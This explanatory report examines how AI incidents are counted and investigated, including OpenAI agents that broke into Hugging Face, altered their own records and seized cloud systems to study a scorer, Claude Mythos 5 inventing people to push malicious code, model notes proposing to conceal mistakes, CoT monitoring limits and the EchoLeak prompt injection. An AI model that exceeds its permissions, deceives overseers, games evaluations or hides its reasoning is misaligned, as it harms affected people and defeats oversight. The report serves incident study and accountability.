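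OpenAI counted something different from the Times and the courts, so its figure doesn't show that journalists missed more than 99.9 per cent of the victims. OpenAI counted signals, meaning words that suggest a person may be in danger. Many people who write about suicide were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have felt better after using it, so the signals can't show whether the chatbot caused the distress, made it worse or helped. The Times and the courts dealt with injuries, in which somebody had already come to harm and a relative or lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had contributed. Their lists include only people whose families noticed the conversations and spoke up, so they are a poor measure of how common such injuries are.

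The two kinds of count also cover different periods. OpenAI's percentages describe one week, while a list of injuries grows as people add cases. The number of people who show signs over a year could be anywhere from close to the weekly total, if the same people show them every week, to 52 times as large, if different people do each week.

Rare signals are hard to measure, even for a company that can read every message. Suppose 0.07 per cent of 800 million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would produce 560,000 correct flags and about 400,000 false ones, making the estimate 71 per cent too high. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. The clinicians it hired to judge ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only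 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. This figure helps show whether the model follows the company's guidelines, but it measures what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people reading it. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, so it used its own standard to decide which replies were unsatisfactory and whether they had improved.

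The Raine case shows how the two kinds of evidence could be connected. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had strong signals about a user who later died, but would not have learned of his death from the conversations alone. OpenAI has disputed responsibility and said ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

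With the families' consent, OpenAI could check how many of the publicly known cases its detectors had flagged. If the detectors had flagged 40 out of 50, that would suggest they catch about four-fifths of similar cases, though well-publicised cases may be unusually obvious. To estimate the number of injuries, somebody would have to follow up a random sample of users, including some the detectors had not flagged, and ask what had happened to them. Until then, nobody can convert OpenAI's percentages into a number of people harmed.

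### Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders could more easily see the harm from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of xAI's social network, X, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results as public replies, so researchers could collect them without the company's help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted in eleven days. It classified about 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in total. The New York Times made a separate estimate for nine of those days.

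| Who counted | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | About 23,000 |
| Elon Musk | Naked images of minors | None that he knew of |

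Sampling error explains almost none of the difference between the first two estimates. With a sample of 20,000, the margin of error on a share of 65 per cent is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images. The difference in what each estimate counted matters far more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, and it included men. It did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests. Its three million therefore include pictures of people who had agreed to them, and perhaps some of people who were already wearing a bikini in the original photograph.

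The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers also had to judge ages by appearance, which adds more uncertainty.

Musk wrote on 14 January 2026 that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement and the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children could both be true, since a picture of a child in a bikini and a sexual pose would count as sexualised but not as naked. He chose a much narrower category than the one people were complaining about. He was also describing his own knowledge rather than giving a count, and did not explain how anyone had searched for such images. On the same day, X announced that it was blocking Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, admitting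 that the wider problem existed.

Outsiders' estimates are also incomplete, because they cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X. Only xAI could count the images that people made privately in the separate Grok app or on its website. Neither xAI nor outsiders could tell from an image whether the person in it had consented, which in many cases only that person would know.

Even so, the two sides could reconcile their counts of Grok images much more easily than OpenAI and its critics could reconcile theirs, because the image is a large part of the harm. An auditor with access to xAI's files could apply both Musk's definition and the campaigners' definition to the same pictures, include the private ones, and compare each picture with the original photograph. Regulators can demand such files. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and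 the European Commission opened one two weeks later. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

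## How much can outside investigators of AI incidents see?

Regulators can demand a company's files, but other outsiders usually see only what the company agrees to show them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days in its offices in July and August 2026. They learned in detail what hundreds of agents had done, but the terms of their visit did not let them examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

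### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had published on 28 July, the day before the agreement: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was worth asking, but it was also the one most likely to shift blame from OpenAI's model to the test.

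METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether such behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. Wijk and colleagues had to leave these questions out. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned remedies.

The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages agents exchanged in May and the takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July. Nearly all the material came from 7 July or later, so the investigators mostly studied a single week. OpenAI's decision to let the test continue was made within the period covered, on 27 June, but the investigation's questions were about the agents and the test, not the staff. The outside report therefore can't explain why nobody stopped the agents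 in time, which is the biggest gap in OpenAI's own account.

The 13 July cut-off leaves another gap. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that the public evidence can't rule out that agents later set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI. He doubted this had happened, but the outside investigators had no chance to check.

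### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and each time they understood the incident better.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The agents' reasoning and the main kinds of message, but not how well they coordinated |
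| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read most messages, and the order of events |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it reveals little about agents that behaved differently, and an outsider who receives only the results can't tell how much is missing. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the additional data would take much longer to collect.

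During the second visit, the investigators estimated that their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30 per cent. It then gathered a much larger set with a simple search for every transcript from the test that mentioned the agents' main message board.

To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, and concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. A check like this tests one set of records against another, so it gives some idea of what is missing, which the size of Anthropic's first search does not.

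But the check would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because the sampled messages came from the same board that OpenAI had used to choose the transcripts. The investigators found agents passing information through other channels, but thought these carried only a small share of it.

Wider access let the investigators correct at least one basic mistake. Messages often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. According to Wijk and colleagues, it was a name, usually of an agent that organised much of the work. With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could also estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could not have got these figures from 285 transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion. In the larger set, they also found that some agents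 had altered parts of their own records.

The investigators also partly answered a question that OpenAI had left open about the prompt. They found that each agent had been instructed to use one specific security flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore broke a rule about method. It is less clear whether anyone had told them which computers were off limits, although one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

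### Why the agents attacked

The investigators had weaker evidence for the agents' motives than for their actions. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could replay the runs with altered evidence, as Anthropic had done for Mythos 5, so the investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written.

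The investigators used an AI tool to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the automated scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. The figures support their conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to study the scorer, but OpenAI's explanation, that the agents wanted solutions, is probably true of some of them.

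The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board on 8 July, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task in the test. The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest three days later. The agents had little reason to steal answers they could already produce, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts.

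OpenAI read several drafts of the outside report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Some figures in the two reports are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, but the 198 tasks that no model solved at OpenAI are only 22 per cent of the total. The share of unsolved tasks should be at least as large as the share of impossible ones. The creators' estimate may be too high, or OpenAI may have counted some tasks as solved when agents had cheated. The investigators could have asked about this if they had seen OpenAI's draft.

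### Redactions, credits and goodwill

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private draft contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but have to trust the investigators about how important it is.

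METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They needed the credits to get through the transcripts, and METR announced the same month that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it would be hard to argue that the credits made the report more favourable.

Future access is harder for METR to replace. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting it, but readers can't tell which passages it affected.

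A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued against calling the report truly independent, because METR and Redwood's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions.

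The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was far more impressed by the outside report than by OpenAI's. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had shown little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture. Platformer admitted that it had misunderstood the agents' motive until the outside report came out, and noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this much. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

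The report was embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests that the company's influence did not make it tame. OpenAI also kept working with METR and Redwood afterwards. In October, METR announced that one employee from each group had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. This is some evidence that a critical report doesn't have to end a working relationship, although it can't show how much more critical the report might otherwise have been. The agreement seems to have restricted which subjects the investigators could cover more than what they could say about them.

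Outside investigators can also be biased. After the investigation, Cotra wrote on her blog that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She had been warning about such risks for years, so a sceptic might suspect her of finding what she expected. Having other researchers examine the same transcripts would best protect against both kinds of bias, but as far as is publicly known, OpenAI has shared them only with these investigators.

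### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR got broader terms from Anthropic on several points. On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the company's four known incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks instead of six days, and METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with it. An extension requires both sides to agree, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it thought necessary.

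The wider choice of transcripts may matter most, because METR should be able to look for incidents that Anthropic has missed, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could not examine whether the attack was part of a pattern. Preparing for the investigation had already led Anthropic to find the fourth incident.

The terms are also closer to what METR had asked for in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires enough access to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and suggested that shorter investigations could establish basic facts sooner. Its visit to OpenAI was closer to the shorter kind.

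METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. Eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November, and on 23 November METR's list of updates had no report on the four incidents. The list is incomplete, though, since it leaves out the August report on OpenAI. A delay would not be surprising, because METR has four incidents to cover and Anthropic may still be reviewing a draft.

Two other METR projects at Anthropic show that what the public learns from an outside review can still depend on whether the company allows publication. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's own account of its risks. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their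 conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

The next assessment had better access but much heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

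Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable. Still, readers are in much the same position as when they read casualty figures based on classified intelligence. They know that somebody outside the company has seen the evidence, which is an improvement, but they can't judge whether that person interpreted it correctly. An incident investigation may need fewer redactions, because a break-in usually reveals less about how to build a better model. But the causes of the incident may lie in training, which companies have a strong commercial reason to keep secret.

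### When the AI Security Institute investigated itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the government, so it is the kind of organisation that might investigate an AI company's incident. In July 2026 it had to investigate an incident of its own, in which agents it was testing for hacking skills had targeted real people on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

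AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives both the number of runs that went wrong and the total, which was 122 runs of one challenge across seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about 21 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent. These rates apply only to one difficult challenge, run with internet access and without the usual safeguards. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made success within the rules appear impossible to the agent.

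AISI accepted much of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access because this had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. The behaviour started on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice the problem until 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

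AISI was more flattering to itself when it cited its "strong safety practices" and said its own procedures had found the behaviour. It did find the behaviour that way, but the procedure was general security monitoring that happened to detect one agent's use of Tor. An agent that attacked people through an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI said it was checking past tests for similar behaviour, so the ten runs may not be the final total.

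AISI's statement about harm also became firmer. In August it said that its investigation had not identified any resulting real-world harm, and that some actions had had a limited real-world effect. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". It had had more than two months to investigate by then, so the stronger claim may be justified. But an investigation can miss harm, and whether the claim is true also depends on whether deceiving a volunteer and wasting his time count as harm.

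AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. Neither blamed the other, although AISI could have blamed how Anthropic trained the model and Anthropic could have blamed how AISI set up the test. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Anthropic called the worst episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count as AISI, nine of 43 runs. This agreement is reassuring, but AISI is not fully independent of Anthropic, because it depends on companies to let it test models with their safeguards off.

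AISI could also run the model again, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the original test. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which makes it harder to treat the problem as specific to Anthropic.

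XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in these experiments. The cause could be better training, or the models could have detected that they were being tested. Anthropic would prefer the first explanation. Both organisations published their reasoning, so other researchers can now try to settle the question.

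AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet settled its scope. METR had not listed the review among its updates by late November. METR is due to examine OpenAI's main competitor and a government institute within a few months of examining OpenAI. Relying on one organisation makes incidents easier to compare, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect all three investigations.

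### Incident lists without inside access

Most outsiders never see a company's transcripts and have to work from public reports. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, most of them news articles. Editors decide whether a report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, then add it to an existing entry or create a new one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans many news stories for AI incidents and for hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and groups stories that seem to describe the same event.

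Human editors can read an article more carefully than software can, but they process fewer articles and depend on what people submit. Software can cover far more news and apply the same rules each day, though it may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Both methods can find only incidents that somebody has noticed and made public.

Anthropic's four incidents show how much press-based lists can miss. The earliest happened in January 2026, but the public didn't hear about any of them until 30 July, or about the January one until 9 September. Recent months will therefore tend to look safer on these lists than they were, until companies disclose what they have found. The lists also can't contain much more detail than the news reports they are built from, which helps explain Wei and Heim's complaint about public databases.

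Incident lists compiled from news stories can also count one incident twice. AISI disclosed its incident in August, but the October analyses led to a second round of stories. XenoSpectrum and Constantin both ran headlines about Mythos 5 and its fake accounts, and neither headline included the July date of the events. Software that grouped stories by date and wording might record a new incident, though an editor who read the articles would probably recognise the earlier one.

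Even a careful editor can find it difficult to decide which events to merge into one incident. AISI counted its whole test as one incident, although it involved ten runs, 19 actions and models from two companies. Another compiler could just as reasonably list the attack on the open-source project separately from the run involving GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a database merged events in one case and split them in the next, its total would mean little.

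Volunteers sometimes find evidence that a company has not disclosed. In September, *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) described an online group called Swarmchasers, whose members look for traces of AI agents on the open web. One member had correctly identified the malicious package that Anthropic's model had uploaded to PyPI, apparently within weeks of Anthropic's first report. Volunteers can do this when an agent leaves something on a public site, but they would not learn of a break-in to a private database unless the owner noticed and disclosed it.

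METR's own incident collection is narrower. It covers agents that went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived the people running them, or both. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. A case can therefore qualify even if nobody was harmed, so the collection is useful for spotting dangerous behaviour early. But it would be a poor place to look for harm caused by an agent that did exactly what its user asked.

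The Substack article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents, and that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. The cheating figure is a rate because the total number of successful runs was known. The 44 incidents don't come with a total number of runs, so they show that agents can misbehave but not how often they do.

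The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have the same problem. The number of entries on such a list depends on three things:

**Incidents on the list = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the list**

Suppose an incident list gains 100 entries one year and 300 the next. If people used AI three times as much and journalists were as likely as before to hear about each incident, the risk per use stayed the same. If use tripled and journalists also became twice as likely to hear about each incident, the risk per use halved. If use and reporting stayed level, the risk per use tripled. Without figures for use and reporting, nobody can tell which of these happened.

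Capture-recapture would not solve this, because the two press-based lists draw on the same sources. Both will probably include incidents that made headlines and miss those that companies never disclosed. The large overlap would make the lists look nearly complete even if most incidents had never reached the news.

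## Do the military causes of undercounting apply to AI companies?

A full count of AI incidents depends largely on what companies find in their own records. AI companies are much better placed than armed forces to work out what their systems did, but not much better at finding out whom the systems hurt. They also have at least as many reasons to stop investigating.

| Cause of military undercounts | Closest counterpart at an AI company | Verdict |
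|---|---|---|
| Cameras miss people inside buildings | Logs hold the model's actions but few of the injuries | Reverses for actions, carries over for injuries |
| Strike records are incomplete | Companies delete logs or never receive them | Carries over |
| Investigators rarely talk to witnesses | Investigators trust the model's own account too much | Reverses |
| A few officers review too many reports | AI reads the records and repeats its mistakes | Weakens |
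| Officers find no matching strike | Companies blame a user, a contractor or a setting | Weakens |
| Commands judge their own conduct | Findings can bring lawsuits and cost revenue | Carries over |

### Actions and injuries

Military assessors once rejected a true report of deaths in Mosul after watching 82 seconds of video. Anthropic, by contrast, had transcripts of what Claude did in the company's four incidents, in which Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. An AI company can store everything a model reads and writes and every command an agent runs.

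However, companies may store transcripts that nobody reads. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes for their own later use, with instructions to conceal mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20 per cent of the samples caught this six weeks later. Sampling is a reasonable way to find a model's habits, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster. Even a perfect monitor that reads one run in five at random has an 80 per cent chance of missing something that happens in a single run. If it happens in ten runs, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 11 per cent.

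Injuries are much harder to see. Once a user closes the window, the company can't see what happens to them, in roughly the way a drone operator can't see who is under a collapsed roof. Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of harm may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build products on a model. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and it marks down older people. The developer has the rankings, the employer knows whom it hired, and the rejected applicants know only that they didn't get the job. They may all miss the pattern.

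### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes which records would help explain an incident. The most important are below, with the ways an investigator can lose them.

| Record | What it can show | How an investigator can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the developer and the user | What the agent had permission to do | The company deletes them on schedule |
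| Tool calls (requests to programs such as a browser) and the replies | Which systems the agent touched, and whether a web page misled it | Another company runs the tool |
| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote while planning | The company withholds it or releases a summary |
| Model version and settings | How to repeat the run | The company retires or changes the model |
| Change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | Nobody kept them |

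Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate the problem. Security researchers found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public advisories leave out the details that would explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or identified the attacker's instructions as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes. An outsider would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace to tell which failure happened and whether Microsoft's patch dealt with it.

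Without change logs, even the developer may struggle to find the cause of a harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together.

Many of these records don't last long. As of 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. The company still had the transcript because the agent was running in one of Anthropic's own tests. If a customer had been running the agent under the default policy and no automated check had flagged it,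 the transcript would have been deleted about six months before the break-in was discovered.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does something risky, such as spending a user's money. Extending the period for an investigation helps only if somebody suspects harm before the logs are deleted. Keeping everything forever would put users' privacy at risk. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has good reason to want the conversation deleted, but an investigator would need it if that person died. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

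Developers that release their models openly may have no records of how they are used. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, and the developer receives no transcript. The person running it might keep logs, delete them or stay anonymous. Private operators can make incidents similarly hard to investigate whatever model they use. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The anonymous operator later came forward, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still rate their confidence that the agent acted on its own as low.

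Repairs can also destroy evidence. When agents overloaded OpenAI's shared system in early July, the company rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board. Copies of many messages presumably survived in the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

Lost data therefore causes undercounting at AI companies, as it did in the military. Armed forces often lost strike data through typing errors and incompatible computer systems, but AI companies delete much of their data by choice, so they could keep more.

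### The model as a witness

Military investigators rarely interviewed civilian witnesses, but people investigating an AI agent have a detailed account that the model wrote at the time, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. They may believe it too readily, as Anthropic did in July when it largely accepted what Mythos 5 had written about being in a simulation.

Researchers can test such accounts by putting a hint into a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 openly released models on 498 questions and found rates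 from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than ordinary models do. Traces are therefore worth reading, but how much an investigator can infer from a missing reason depends heavily on the model. Suppose that, before reading the trace, an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular instruction caused the behaviour. The trace doesn't mention it. If the model acknowledges real influences 25 per cent of the time, and never mentions false ones, the probability falls only to 43 per cent:

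**0.5 × 0.75 ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43**

If the model acknowledges them 89.9 per cent of the time, it falls to 9 per cent. An investigator who assumes the 89.9 per cent rate when the first rate is correct makes the same mistake as the officers who thought a house was empty because the video showed no one.

Hint tests use short questions, whereas agents in cybersecurity tests work for hours and may need to write down their reasoning to make progress. The evidence on whether models need their written reasoning is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much the answers of 16 leading models depended on each step of it. For the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reasons at length, 54 per cent were necessary on school mathematics problems. Written reasoning is probably better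 evidence when the task is too hard for the model to do without it.

A trace can also look responsible when the model has changed its task. One set of tests in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) required models to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1 per cent of Claude's traces, the reasoning contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the answer was then unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3 per cent. Someone reading only Claude's reasoning would need the original instruction to notice the change of task, which is one reason to keep prompts and traces together.

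Findings also depend on which text the investigator reads and what the model has been told about its audience. Young searched for keywords that showed a model had noticed the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A company that shares its model's answers but keeps the reasoning private is withholding the better evidence. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

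The newest models' reasoning traces may be less reliable evidence than those of the models involved in the summer's incidents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a trace can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then make up a justification, it may need to write in order to reason but produce text that doesn't match its reasoning, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each requires a separate test, and no leading developer publishes results for all three. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor it through its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, although this doesn't mean the model used that ability to deceive anyone.

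Armed forces undercounted harm because they collected too little testimony. AI companies may make the opposite mistake and rely too heavily on the model's own account. They can check that account in a way armed forces can't, by replaying a run with some of the evidence changed, as Anthropic did before revising its explanation.

### When AI reads the files

Three officers with other duties couldn't properly investigate thousands of reports. Anthropic used AI to help search 481 million transcripts, so a shortage of people no longer means that most records go unread. But any errors the AI makes when reading carry over into the investigation, as METR's investigators found when their analysis agents mistook an agent's name for a stage of a project.

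Automated readers can disagree widely even about simple questions. Young describes three methods of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint, all applied to the same 10,276 cases. Their rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so the methods must have labeled at least 1,300 cases differently. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than by chance. Deciding whether an agent knew that it was attacking a real company is surely harder than deciding whether a model acknowledged a hint.

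An AI reader may make the same mistake every time, unlike a busy officer, whose mistakes are scattered. If two readers each miss 20 per cent of the incidents and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent. If both are copies of one model and misread the same sort of transcript, together they could still miss 20 per cent. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the monitored model isn't trying to deceive it. They recommend that developers include such a case when testing how much reading the trace helps a monitor.

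A small spot check by people can reveal that an AI reader misses many incidents, but it can't show that the reader found every rare and serious one. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in the final stage of Anthropic's search. Suppose that staff had then read 300 of them at random and found no missed incidents. Up to about 1 per cent of the transcripts, or 92,000, could still have contained one. To be reasonably sure that Claude had missed fewer than 100, staff would have to have read about 276,000 transcripts and again found none.

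Overall, the military's staffing problem is still less serious for AI companies, because a search that misses a fifth of the incidents is much better than leaving most of the files unopened.

### Somebody else's fault

Officers closed many military cases because they found no strike near the reported deaths. An AI company with the right transcript seldom has this problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid grouped recent incidents into 16 entries and graded the evidence for each. They had high confidence that an AI agent was responsible in 13 entries, but high confidence in the stated cause in only one, an academic experiment on pricing. The first figure is high partly because most of the cases were disclosed by developers, who would rarely disclose an incident they couldn't trace to their own model.

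Outsiders without transcripts still have to match events, much as Airwars does. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found evidence in public web-scanning records that agents had tried to exploit public data providers on three occasions in May and June 2026. It linked two of the attempts to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. Only the transcripts could show whose agent made the third attempt.

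For AI companies, the stronger temptation is to admit that their model did it but blame a user, a contractor or a wrong setting. That explanation may be correct. Anthropic's break-ins, for example, did depend on a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had modified the standing instructions it gives the chatbot. A change log would let an outsider check when that happened and who approved it.

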